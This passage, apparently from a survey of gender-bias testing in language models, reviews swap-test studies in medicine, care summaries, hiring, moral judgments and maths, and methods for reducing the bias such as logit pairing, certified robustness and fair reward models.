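Some of the changed recommendations would have left patients with less care. Shifts towards telling a patient to manage at home were 5.2 points more common after the gender swap than in the repeat runs. Gourabathina and colleagues also compared the recommendations with doctors' answers and found that wrongly telling a patient to manage at home, which could leave a condition untreated, rose by 5.1 points.

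The study attributes the disparities to general brittleness, not to a consistent effect of any particular edit. The figures pool patients swapped from female to male with patients swapped from male to female, so they do not show a bias against one sex. They also do not show that the swap reduced care overall, because a model that becomes less stable will make more changes in both directions, and overall accuracy stayed about the same.

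The study found that edits to patients' messages tended to affect advice on whether to visit a clinic more for women than for men. Extra spaces, for instance, led to about 7% more errors for female patients. But this compares different people with different complaints. A swap test would have to add the same spaces to the male and female versions of each message and check whether errors increased more for the female version.

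### Summaries of care records

Social workers in England write descriptions of what an older person can and can't do. If a language model summarises these, a manager who reads only the summary may base the person's care on it. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested such summaries for gender bias, using records written at a London local authority between 2010 and 2020. The people described were 82.5 years old on average.

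Rickman removed records that would not describe a comparable situation after a swap, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence. Llama 3 corrected the spelling and punctuation in the rest and then wrote the swapped versions. A program discarded pairs whose sentences no longer matched in number or length, which left 617 pairs. Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 7B, both from 2024, and BART and T5, both from 2019, summarised both versions at six length settings, which produced 29,616 summaries.

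Rickman compared how positive or negative the language of the summaries was, how often they mentioned themes such as physical health, and how often each word appeared. Rickman considered three programs for scoring sentiment and dropped one because it gave different scores to the male and female versions of the original records.

The models differed sharply:

- Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women on any measure.
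- BART and T5 showed some differences in sentiment and word choice.
- Gemma showed the largest differences. Its summaries of men were more negative, said more about physical and mental health, and described health conditions more directly. It downplayed women's needs more often.

Gemma's more negative language about men may disadvantage women, because in this setting negative language describes a person's needs, and councils allocate care according to need. If a summary mentions a man's poor health but uses vaguer language for a woman with the same record, she may receive less help. Someone who looked only at sentiment could miss this risk and conclude that Gemma was biased against men. Rickman did not test whether social workers would make different decisions after reading the summaries, so the harm to women is plausible but undemonstrated.

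The study had no paraphrase baseline, but random sensitivity to wording would not easily explain the differences Rickman found, which followed the gender in the text. The records included 361 originally about women and 256 about men, so the female and male versions each contained many original and many swapped texts. An artefact of the rewriting would therefore largely have affected both versions.

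*Sex and gender in digital mental health*, a later commentary, draws on this contrast between Gemma and Llama 3. It attributes the bias to one model's training choices and argues that picking a model is itself a clinical decision. The contrast shows that a model can summarise these records without a detectable gender difference, but it can't show what causes the bias, since the two models differ in data, design and training. A care service would also need to test the exact version it plans to use.

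### Why the results differ

The studies seem to disagree about how large the effect of a gender swap is and whether it has a direction. Much of this could come from their designs:

| Study | What the researchers compared | Runs | Control for other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EQUITRIAGE* | Five urgency levels | One per text | Repeat runs for Gemini; name changes for two models |
| *Sense and Sensitivity* | Three yes-or-no answers | Majority of three | Doctors; changes of tone |
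| *The Medium is the Message* | Yes-or-no answers taken from free text | Three | Repeat runs; typos and other edits |
| Rickman | Sentiment, themes and words in summaries | One per length setting | Sentiment programs tested on the original records |

A scale with five levels has four boundaries where a small change in the model's assessment can flip the answer, while a yes-or-no question has one. Taking the majority of three answers also removes some random flips. Both differences would tend to give the emergency study higher flip rates, even if the models were equally sensitive to gender.

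The choice of control matters just as much. *The Medium is the Message* compared gender swaps with repeat runs. Yang and colleagues compared them with matched paraphrases, using similar texts from MedPerturb, and found no significant effect of gender. The two studies also used different versions of Llama, so the control may not explain the whole difference in results.

The direction of a bias is easiest to find with a large sample and a measure that shows which way the answers shift. *EQUITRIAGE* had both, and its texts gave the patient's name and gender in the first line, whereas a long Reddit post may give the gender only once, as "28F". Its emergency cases also included many patients with chest pain, for whom DeepSeek and Gemini showed their strongest bias. *Sense and Sensitivity* reported accuracy, which does not distinguish wrong answers that gave the patient too much care from those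 that gave too little.

The results of Guerra-Adames and colleagues (2025) and *EQUITRIAGE* mostly agree when expressed in the same units. Guerra-Adames and colleagues studied more than 150,000 emergency admissions in Bordeaux and found that identical cases received a less urgent score about 2.1% more often when the patient was female. *EQUITRIAGE* describes its effects as substantially larger, but it compares that percentage with its F/M ratios, which leave out all the pairs that did not flip. Over all pairs, the net shift against women was 1.7 points for Gemini and 4.4 for DeepSeek, which places the Bordeaux figure between the two.

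## Results of swap tests outside medicine

One of the first large swap tests examined programs that estimate how strongly a text expresses an emotion. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) used 11 templates to generate 8,640 short sentences, called the Equity Evaluation Corpus. "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated" are a typical pair. Most pairs used nouns like these, some used "she" and "he", and others used first names. Fifty teams in a competition ran their systems on the corpus without knowing its purpose and submitted 219 sets of scores between 0 and 1.

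In 167 of the 219 submissions, sentences about one gender scored consistently higher. Which gender scored higher depended on the emotion. For joy, 25 submissions scored women higher and 8 scored men higher, while for fear, 12 scored women higher and 23 scored men higher. The average differences were small, at most 0.03, but in the most extreme pair, changing one word moved the score by 0.34.

A swap typically moved the other 52 submissions' scores by about 0.04 on the four emotions in the test, roughly twice as much as in the biased systems, but the increases and decreases cancelled out. Most of these 52 systems also did poorly on ordinary tweets. A system could therefore look unbiased because its scores were erratic.

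Researchers still use the corpus to check sentiment and toxicity classifiers, according to the survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025). Newer tests mostly use longer and more realistic texts, such as whole CVs and accounts of personal conflicts. These tests also examine what a model writes, and some include "they" and neopronouns.

### Hiring

In several recent experiments, language models favoured women when judging candidates and men when setting pay. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on CVs that were identical except for the first name. The models were more likely to hire the woman and rated her as more qualified, but recommended a lower salary for her. In a study described in Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models*, researchers changed the names and pronouns in CVs and interview transcripts, and the models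 rated women and people of colour above white men.

Reviews of earlier work find the same tendency, with exceptions. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan, describes higher scores for women as widespread. It also cites a study in which ChatGPT, when screening candidates, repeated the emphasis on leadership and technical skill found in job adverts for male-dominated fields.

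*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on pay. It also reviews earlier studies. In one, a GPT model scored about 361,000 CVs and favoured women overall but gave Black men lower scores. In another, adding realistic context to the prompts produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates.

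For their own experiment, Keita and colleagues took 2,484 anonymised CVs and made twelve versions of each, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups, without changing the qualifications or past jobs. They gave every version to five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, and one each from DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) twice, once with the model acting as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. The models estimated a salary, suggested ten jobs and wrote a short recommendation.

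The average salary estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male version in all ten combinations of model and role. For GPT-4o mini in the recruiter's role, the difference was $899. The lists of suggested jobs differed less clearly by gender, though management jobs appeared slightly more often for men.

These versions differed in more than gender. One candidate appeared as "Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her)", an understanding professional and people manager, and as "Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him)", a technical professional and technical lead. A recruiter might reasonably expect a technical lead to earn more than a people manager, regardless of gender.

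Keita and colleagues varied the header (name, title and pronouns) and the descriptions independently on 300 CVs, using four models, to separate their effects. A male header with unchanged descriptions raised the salary estimate in three of the four models in the recruiter's role, but in only one in the senior expert's role. The male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in all four models in both roles. Where the header had a detectable effect, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the total gap.

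The header changes the name, title and pronouns together, so the experiment doesn't show how much the pronouns contribute. A version that added "she/her" or "he/him" to a CV with only initials would isolate their effect. Tests in which a model chooses between two candidates also need to present each pair in both orders. Kumar and colleagues found that the order of two options can strongly affect a model's choice of pronoun, and it could also affect a choice between CVs.

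When a model rates women higher but estimates lower salaries for them, it may be predicting what they earn, since women earn less on average in many occupations. Such an estimate could be accurate as a prediction but unfair as the basis for an offer. This explanation is weaker when a model *recommends* lower pay for a candidate it has just rated as more qualified. In either case, an employer who audits only the ratings would miss the difference in pay.

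### Blame and advice

Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, tested whether models respond differently to the same bad behaviour in a personal conflict depending on whether a man or a woman is responsible. Their test set, GAMA-Bench, has 1,298 scenarios, each written as a request for advice from the person who behaved badly. In one, the narrator, who runs a small apiary with a partner, has spent the money for the bees' winter sugar on something else.

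Language models wrote the scenarios with placeholders for the people involved. Other models checked them for hints of gender, and human experts removed unsuitable scenarios. A program then filled in the genders. Ten models answered both versions of each scenario, and Gemini 3 Pro analysed their answers. For example, it counted punitive and sympathetic words and judged whether each answer put all the blame on the narrator.

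This table shows how often five of the models put all the blame on the narrator, with the male narrator first:

| Model | Conflicts with a partner | Conflicts in public or at work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2% / 67.9% | 78.2% / 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9% / 66.6% | 61.4% / 51.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.2% / 61.0% | 71.4% / 66.1% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 76.7% / 39.3% | 70.9% / 68.2% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 95.7% / 88.2% | 84.3% / 82.5% |

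All ten models blamed men more often in both kinds of conflict, a consistency that random variation would not produce. The average gap was 23 percentage points for conflicts with a partner and 6 points for public conflicts. In the partner conflicts, answers to men also averaged 3.3 more punitive words and 1.3 fewer sympathetic ones. The models treated the public conflicts as about equally serious for both genders.

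Gemini's analysis could be biased. When Si and colleagues repeated it with GPT-5.4, the gap went in the same direction in 97.5% of comparisons. But both models are among the ten that treated men more harshly, so they might share a bias as judges too. A check with human readers is more convincing. Three people compared 200 pairs of answers without knowing the narrator's gender, and Gemini's judgments of which answer was harsher or more sympathetic matched theirs 76% to 83% of the time.

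Some difference in the advice might be justified. A man who grabs his girlfriend's arm is, on average, more likely to injure her than a woman who does the same to her boyfriend, so a stronger safety warning could be reasonable when the man does it. The gaps in punitive language and seriousness were largest for mild violence. But the gap in blame was larger for invasions of privacy, such as reading a partner's messages (26 points), than for mild violence (19 points), so physical danger can't explain most of it.

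Si and colleagues also tested several sizes and versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. The larger models did not have smaller gaps, and versions that reason step by step before answering were sometimes more uneven.

### Harsher on men, or more protective of women?

The partner conflicts in GAMA-Bench change two people's genders at once. The man who spends the sugar money has a girlfriend, and the woman who spends it has a boyfriend. The models may assign more blame to men who behave badly, or they may assign more blame when a woman is affected. In the public conflicts, only the narrator's gender changes, and the gap in blame is about a quarter as large. This is some evidence for the second explanation, but the two kinds of conflict also differ in other ways.

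Sharma and colleagues designed their experiment to separate these effects. Their rewritten Reddit posts vary the narrator's gender and the other party's gender independently. Four models decided whether the narrator was at fault. The last two columns of the table show how the odds of blaming the narrator changed when the narrator became a woman, and when the other party did:

| Model | Verdicts that flipped | Flips that favoured women | Narrator becomes a woman | Other party becomes a woman |
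|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 73% | 35% lower | 9.2 times as high |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.2% | 73% | 52% lower | 8.1 times as high |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 6.3% | 64% | 26% lower | 3.5 times as high |
| Qwen 32B | 19.1% | 64% | 9% lower | 2.7 times as high |

All four models did both things, but the gender of the person affected mattered much more. In one post, the narrator refuses to move near a partner's university because of rent and student debt. All four models considered this reasonable when the partner was a boyfriend, but three of them blamed the narrator when the partner was a girlfriend.

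The multipliers make the effect look larger than it is in practice. They describe the change in odds for a given post, and for most posts the verdict was so clear that even a large change in odds did not reverse it. Flips in favour of women outnumbered flips against them by 1.7% to 5.2% of all pairs.

Some of the flips are probably random. When Sharma and colleagues repeated some of the questions, 7% to 10% of GPT-5 mini's verdicts differed from its majority verdict on the same text. But random flips should favour men as often as women, and the observed flips did not.

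Sharma and colleagues also tested another explanation, that models react to whether the two people have the same gender. Swapping one person's gender changes this, and in a romantic conflict it turns a same-sex couple into an opposite-sex one or the reverse. If models reacted to this, the effect of the other party's gender would depend on the narrator's, but the tests found no significant dependence in any model.

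When a swap changes a model's verdict, either verdict could be the wrong one. In some cases, a model assigned blame only when the other party was a woman. Reddit users had voted on the original posts, and posts where they blamed the narrator were overrepresented among these cases. In some of them, the model's mistake may have been to excuse bad behaviour towards a man.

#### Ten recent models and one dilemma

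A more extreme test suggests that the size of this bias varies greatly between models. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, asked ten models whether it would be acceptable to abuse a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Each model answered each version 50 times, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A second pair of questions replaced "abuse" with "torture".

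Six models accepted the abuse of a man more readily than the abuse of a woman. GPT-5.5's average was 1.04 for a woman and 6.10 for a man, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave 4.79 and 5.06. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 1.48 for abusing a woman and 7.00 for abusing a man, but 7.00 for torturing either, so its reaction seems to depend more on the phrase "abuse a woman" than on a general reluctance to harm women.

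Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot always chose 1, and DeepSeek V4-Flash always chose 7. All three would pass a swap test, although at least one of the two answers must be badly wrong.

These averages leave out refusals, so they can miss part of a bias. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 16 of the 50 questions about abusing a woman and none of those about abusing a man.

Repeating a question 50 times gives a precise estimate of how a model answers that question, but gives little information about other dilemmas. The study therefore shows large differences between models only on one unusual sentence and its variants. The GenderBench report used a broader set of tests and found that the models it evaluated behaved very similarly and generally treated women better. Both findings could be correct, because the two studies used different tests and models.

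#### Pronouns in single sentences

The experiments above mostly change several words at once. In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) used shorter texts, such as a sentence in which someone claims to deserve a raise for working hard. They wrote 27 versions of each of 550 sentences, varying the pronouns, names and descriptions, and asked nine models whether each claim was fair.

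Every model accepted claims by women more often than claims by men, with differences from 2.4 percentage points in a small DeepSeek model to 14 in Gemma 2 27B. Most models accepted claims by non-binary people even more often. GPT-4o mini accepted their claims 5.2 points more often than women's and 9.8 points more often than men's. This leniency made it less accurate, because half of the original claims were unfair and it accepted too many of those.

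The non-binary versions contain phrases such as "They, a non-binary person, deserve a raise", which are much less natural than "She deserves a raise". Kohankhaki and colleagues argued that such unusual phrases can distort a test by themselves. The comparison between women and men has less of this problem, but it also mixes plain pronouns with names and phrases such as "as a woman". The reported averages therefore don't show the effect of "he" and "she" alone.

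### Mathematics problems

The answer to a calculation does not depend on anyone's gender, so mathematics problems make good invariant pairs. They also have an answer key, which most moral dilemmas lack. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) took 100 school-level word problems that each mention one named person and wrote each problem with eleven sets of pronouns: "he", "she", "they" and eight sets of neopronouns, including "xe", "ze" and "thon".

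Accuracy was mostly stable across the pronouns for all 22 models. The best two, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3, solved 92% of the problems on average, and the strongest models lost little accuracy even on the rarest pronouns. The weakest, GPT-2, solved 2%, so its accuracy could hardly fall.

Shan and colleagues summarise the variation with a performance equality score:

PE = 1 / (1 + σ/μ)

where μ is the average accuracy over the eleven pronoun sets and σ is the standard deviation between them. A model with an average of 80% and a standard deviation of 2 points scores 0.98. DeepSeek-R1, which they tested separately because it often did not follow the prompt format, averaged 84% and scored 0.95. That implies a standard deviation of about 4 points, and with only 100 problems, chance could account for much of it. The test is too small to rule out differences of a few points in any one model.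 As in the medical tests, stable accuracy can also hide flips in opposite directions.

The same models had much more trouble using neopronouns in their own writing. When Shan and colleagues asked them to continue texts about a person with stated pronouns, the best model, Claude 4, used the right ones only 75% of the time on average. *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark, MISGENDERED, on which accuracy for neopronouns was below 10% when models had no examples to follow.

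A model can solve a problem about how many apples someone has left without knowing how to use "xyr" itself. The problems also mention only one named person, so there is little doubt about whom a pronoun refers to. Problems about two people might be harder, especially with "they", which could mean either of them or both. In another task, Gautam and colleagues found that adding a second person with different pronouns sharply reduced accuracy.

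### What a swap leaves in the text

A gender swap changes only explicit gender words, so any other clue to gender stays the same. Suppose a model ignores pronouns but lowers its salary estimate by $2,000 whenever a CV contains the phrase "people manager". If the phrase appears in 60% of women's CVs and 20% of men's, the estimates for women will be $800 lower on average than those for men. Swapping the pronouns leaves the phrase in place, so both versions of every CV get the same estimate and the test misses the gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues similarly found that gaps between men and women remained after they removed the pronouns from the biographies they studied.

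Models do associate such clues with gender. In a separate experiment, Bolzoni and Capraro gave their ten models short phrases that sounded like a child's writing, for example about a doll or a Superman figure, and asked them to imagine the writer. GPT-5.5's guesses matched the stereotype about 90% of the time, and Qwen3.6 attributed every stereotypically masculine phrase to a boy. A few of the phrases stated the writer's gender, which raises these figures slightly.

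#### The wording of a request

A user's way of writing can be a proxy for gender too. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026), a Johns Hopkins University study, tested whether language models respond differently to wording that earlier research associates with women, including hedges ("maybe", "I think"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" in place of "I", and adjectives such as "lovely".

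The researchers collected 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request twice, once with more of these features and once in a more direct style associated with men. In one pair, the direct version is an instruction to compose an email about a team's mid-year review, while the other begins "Let's compose an email together". Four models, including GPT-4 and Gemma 2 27B, then answered both versions.

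Requests in the style associated with women generally received plainer and less formal replies, although not on every measure or in every model. On a common scale of formality, GPT-4's replies to email requests averaged 60.2 for this style and 63.1 for the direct one. For job applications, the averages were 66.0 and 67.7. The resignation letters were too few for a clear result.

Van Koevering and Field then added an instruction to sign the letter with a common male or female name. The name had virtually no effect on the replies, but the wording still affected them. A tester who swapped only the name would have concluded that the model treated men and women alike.

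To see how the model represents these features, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal values of a small Llama model. The classifiers identified the style of a request with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7%. Both were easiest to identify in the same layer. The model may treat hedging as a sign that the user is a woman, or it may respond to hedging whoever writes it, and this result doesn't show which. In either case, if women hedge more often, they will receive the plainer replies more often.

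#### How strong the evidence is

One possible explanation is that models partly copy the style of the request. Van Koevering and Field consider this explanation insufficient because the request's formality explained less than 9% of the variation in the replies' formality. But replies vary for many reasons, such as the subject of the email, so a small share of the total variation can still account for a small average gap. The two styles of email request differed by 15 points in formality and their replies by only 3, as weak copying would produce.

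Another possibility is that the measurements include more than the requested document. In the researchers' example, the reply to "Let's compose an email together" offers friendly help before giving the draft. Such an introduction makes the whole reply less formal, even if the email is just as formal. Scoring only the draft would avoid this problem.

The rewritten requests were also somewhat artificial. Human readers rated the direct versions about as realistic as genuine requests (4.33 and 4.37 out of 5), but rated the versions in the style associated with women only 3.35. Those versions contained about nine hedges per email request, but hedges appeared in only about 5% of the real-world text the researchers examined. The effect on ordinary requests is therefore probably smaller.

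It is also unclear whether the plainer replies are worse, since many people prefer a readable email. GPT-4 compared 105 pairs of documents on how competent the writer seemed. It favored the writer of the document for the direct request in 25 pairs and the other writer in 11, and rated the writers equal in 67.

#### Testing proxies directly

A tester must change a proxy to detect its effect. Keita and colleagues, and Van Koevering and Field, did this by using four versions of each text, which combined a male or female name with one of two styles of wording. This design measures the effect of the name or the wording while holding the other constant.

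In Keita and colleagues' experiment, the header had no detectable effect on three of the four models when they acted as a senior HR expert, but the descriptions changed the salary estimate in all four. A swap test limited to names and pronouns would have detected no bias in those three models.

However, the tester must know which proxies to look for, and a CV may contain dozens. Wording is also more likely than a pronoun to be relevant to the decision. "Technical lead" and "people manager" describe different jobs, so a salary difference may be justified. A preference for "decisive" over "empathetic" is harder to defend for most jobs. The tester therefore has to decide for each proxy, as for pronouns, whether the answer should stay the same after a swap.

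## Training models to give the same answer after a swap

A developer whose model fails a swap test can change its training so that gender words affect its answers less. Nadkarni and colleagues did this at the earliest stage, by swapping pronouns in the text a language model learns from. Most methods are used later, when a developer trains a model to classify texts or to give better answers as a chatbot.

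### Masking, swapped copies and logit pairing

Garg and colleagues compared three early methods on a classifier that detects toxic comments. They used 50 terms for social groups, such as "gay" and "Muslim", but the same methods apply to gender words.

Masking replaces every listed word with the same placeholder, so the two texts of a swapped pair become identical and must get the same answer. Proxies, which are unlisted words that hint at the same information, stay in the text and can still affect the answer. A masked model also can't give different answers to the two texts of an asymmetric pair, where the swap should change the answer, and in a text about a man and a woman it loses information about who did what. The shared answer can also be wrong. With masking, the classifier rated both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" as 61% likely to be toxic, so at a cut-off of 50%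 it would flag both harmless sentences.

Adding swapped copies with unchanged labels to the training data evens out how often each gender word occurs with each label. In the earlier example, "she" occurred in 90% of the nurses' biographies and 20% of the surgeons'. Adding the copies brings both figures to 50%, so the word's contribution to the log-odds falls to ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. But this training never compares the model's outputs for the two texts in a pair, so a classifier can label both correctly and still give them quite different scores.

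Logit pairing penalises that difference directly. For each text x with label y and swapped copy x′, the training minimises

J(f(x), y) + λ · |g(x) − g(x′)|

where J is the ordinary loss for a poor prediction, f(x) is the predicted probability, g(x) is the log-odds and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If a positive review has log-odds of 0.83 with "he" and 0.43 with "she", its ordinary loss is 0.36 and its penalty at λ = 1 is 0.40, which gives a total of 0.76.

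Garg and colleagues used 35 of the terms in training and held out the rest, to see whether the classifier would also become less sensitive to terms it had not been trained to ignore. The table shows the average change in the predicted probability when one term replaces another in a harmless comment:

| Method | Terms used in training | Held-out terms |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.140 | 0.091 |
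| Masking | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Swapped copies | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 |

Logit pairing almost eliminated the gap for the training terms, but even the strongest penalty reduced it by only about a sixth for other terms. A developer who lists "he" and "she" but omits "husband" can expect little protection against swaps of that word.

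None of the methods noticeably reduced the classifier's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It stayed between 0.962 and 0.964. But among toxic comments that mentioned a group, the classifier with λ = 5 missed 83 that the ordinary one caught, and caught only 20 that the ordinary one missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 belonged to asymmetric pairs, in which the comment was toxic because of the particular group it named.

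Garg and colleagues tried to protect such comments by applying the penalty only to harmless ones, but the average gap for the training terms on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. The training had given the identity terms nearly the same internal representation, so the classifier could no longer distinguish them in any comment. Limiting the penalty to invariant pairs is therefore not enough to preserve the right answers on asymmetric ones.

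### Certified training

Logit pairing makes differences small on the training texts but doesn't guarantee that they will be small on a new text. Certified training can provide that guarantee, which is useful when an attacker can also change words other than the gendered ones. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, the film reviews had a median of 10^31 permitted variants, far too many to check one by one.

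#### Interval bounds

The method in that study, interval bound propagation, checks all the variants at once:

1. Represent each word as a list of numbers, as neural networks normally do.
2. At each position in the text, find the lowest and highest value of each number among the permitted words.
3. Calculate the lowest and highest values that each layer of the network could produce from these intervals.
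4. If every score in the final interval gives the correct label, the label is certified.

Suppose one of the numbers is 0.2 for "he" and 0.5 for "she", and the network doubles it and adds 1 to get a score. The score must lie between 1.4 and 2.0. If positive scores mean "harmless", the network classifies the text as harmless with either pronoun.

The intervals can be much wider than the true range. Suppose "he" is (0, 1), "she" is (1, 0) and the score is the sum of the two numbers. Both words give a score of 1, but the method treats the numbers as independent and allows anything from 0 to 2. Training therefore has to produce a network for which the bounds are narrow. It minimises

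(1 − κ) · ordinary loss + κ · upper bound on the loss

where κ is between 0 and 1. The intervals start with zero width and widen as training proceeds. On film reviews, this raised accuracy under attack to 75%, compared with 8% after ordinary training and 35% when the researchers only added altered copies to the training data.

The method is hard to use on deep networks because the intervals tend to widen at every layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) could not obtain a usable certificate for BERT this way. The method also lets every word change independently. If the permitted substitutions include "he" for "she", the guarantee has to cover texts that call the same person "he" in one sentence and "she" in the next, which is stricter than a swap test requires.

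#### Random smoothing

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses only the model's answers, so it works with BERT. It replaces each word of a text with one chosen at random from a set of similar words, classifies the result and repeats this many times. The final answer is the most common label.

If an attacker replaces a word with a synonym, the random words now come from the synonym's set, which largely overlaps with the original one. The vote therefore can't change much. Let oᵢ be the smallest overlap between the set for word i and the set for any permitted replacement, as a share of the set. The share of votes for a label can change by at most

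q = 1 − o₁ · o₂ · … · o_L

where L is the number of words. If the winning label leads by more than 2q, no permitted substitution can change the answer. For example, if an attacker can replace three words, each with an overlap of 95%, q is 0.14. A vote of 90% to 10% is safe, because the lead of 0.80 exceeds 0.29. A vote of 60% to 40% is not.

If "he" and "she" have the same set, the two versions of a text produce the same random variants with the same probabilities, so the vote can't depend on the pronoun. The effect is close to that of masking, with the same drawback for asymmetric pairs.

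An attack lowered an ordinary BERT classifier's accuracy on film reviews from 91% to 20%. With smoothing, Ye and colleagues certified correct labels for 87% of the reviews. The certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty because it relies on a random sample of votes. Each answer also requires many runs of the model. Larger sets of random words obscure the text's meaning, and a simpler network's accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 88% with sets of up to 100 words to 68% with sets of up to 1,000.

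Both kinds of certificate apply to one text and its permitted variants. Zhang and colleagues found, using beam search, that a classifier trained to resist synonym attacks can still fail on a sentence that differs from the original by a word or two.

#### Does robustness to synonyms reduce bias?

In *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers with both methods and measured differences in error rates between groups. One task was to detect toxicity in comments that mentioned various genders and sexual orientations. The other was to predict the occupations of men and women from their biographies in the Bias in Bios dataset.

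For the toxicity classifier, they took the difference between each group's rate of false alarms and the overall rate, did the same for the rate of detected toxic comments, and added up all the differences. For the biographies, they used only the rate of correctly recognised occupations. These are the results for interval bounds:

| Training | Gap, toxicity | AUC, toxicity | Gap, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
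| Ordinary | 0.508 | 0.957 | 0.131 |
| Interval bounds, synonyms only | 0.184 | 0.913 | 0.127 |
| Interval bounds, synonyms and gender pairs | 0.237 | 0.947 | 0.104 |

Training with synonyms alone greatly reduced the gap on toxicity, even though the substitution sets did not include direct gender swaps such as "boy" for "girl". It also lowered AUC somewhat and barely changed the gap on biographies. Adding pairs such as "he" and "she" reduced the biographies gap but made the toxicity gap larger than with synonyms alone. Random smoothing with BERT gave the same pattern. With synonyms alone, the toxicity gap fell from 0.553 to 0.286 and the biographies gap from 0.148 to 0.134. With gender pairs added, the gaps were 0.347 and 0.097.

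Pruksachatkun and colleagues suggest that the gender pairs helped only with comments that mention men or women, because the list had no words for non-binary people or sexual orientation. This could explain why the other groups did not benefit, but not why the total gap grew. With interval bounds, the whole increase came from false alarms, where the gap rose from 0.005 to 0.062. The gap in detected toxic comments hardly changed. A classifier that rarely flags anything has almost no false alarms for any group, so the 0.005 may partly reflect too little flagging. The higher AUC with gender pairs would fit a classifier that had become more useful again.

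The researchers also checked which words most influenced the predictions. On a sample of comments, gender words appeared among the top five 37 times for the ordinary network and 23 times for the network trained with interval bounds. But they had chosen comments that the ordinary network wrongly flagged and the other network got right, which favours the new training. They did not report how often predictions changed after a gender swap, so it is unclear whether the classifiers would pass a swap test.

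### Reward models that react to gender

A chatbot's reply has no single log-odds score that a developer could pair. Developers often improve chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores responses. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model learns from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. If its scores depend on gender, the chatbot can learn the same dependence.

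Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, added "I am a woman." to the start of one copy of a response and "I am a man." to the start of another. A reward model based on Llama 2 7B and trained on legal advice from Reddit scored the "woman" copy higher about 90% of the time. Adding "I am a woman." to the worse of two answers lowered the model's accuracy by 18 percentage points, from 79%. Before training on the Reddit data, language models differed in which prefixes they preferred. Afterwards they all tended to favour "woman", which suggests that the preference came from the data.

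Adding copies of the training examples with random prefixes made the reward model's accuracy depend much less on the prefix. Training with only racial prefixes also reduced the effect of gender prefixes, though less. The training generalised better than Garg and colleagues found for held-out terms, perhaps because all the prefixes had the same form and position.

Some other reward models favour men. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, scored 240 pairs of Winogender sentences that differed only in the pronoun. Skywork-8B gave the male version the higher score in 73% of pairs, while Eurus-RM-7B gave the female version the higher score in 65%. ArmoRM-8B was almost evenly split, but on another test it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models they studied closely. Across 24 models, those ranked higher on a standard benchmark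 did not tend to have less gender bias on Winogender, so a developer can't avoid the problem by choosing a highly ranked reward model.

### Why normalising the rewards is not enough

Demir and colleagues measured the problem in a newer Skywork reward model by changing the gender in the prompt and keeping the response the same. The response scored higher under the male prompt 74% of the time, and the average gap in favor of the male prompt was 0.24 points. The gap was 0.38 for responses written for the male prompt and 0.09 for those written for the female prompt. They separate these gaps into a constant advantage of about 0.24 for male prompts and a bonus of about 0.15 for a response scored under the prompt it was written for.

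An invented example shows why the bonus matters more than the constant. Suppose a woman and a man ask the same question, and the reward model scores two possible answers like this:

| Answer | Woman's prompt | Man's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 6 | 8 |
| Direct list of steps | 5 | 9 |

The man's prompt gets higher scores overall, but GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the training method in the study, compares only responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the chatbot gives each answer once per prompt, the reassuring answer gets +1 for the woman and −1 for the man, and the list of instructions gets the opposite. This removes the man's overall advantage, but the chatbot still learns to reassure women and give men instructions.

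One remedy is to correct the reward model. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) train the reward model with a penalty that keeps growing while a fairness condition is violated. They prove an upper limit on the violation that remains after training. This limit shrinks with more training and more data from the smallest group. They also show that a fairer reward model leads to a fairer chatbot.

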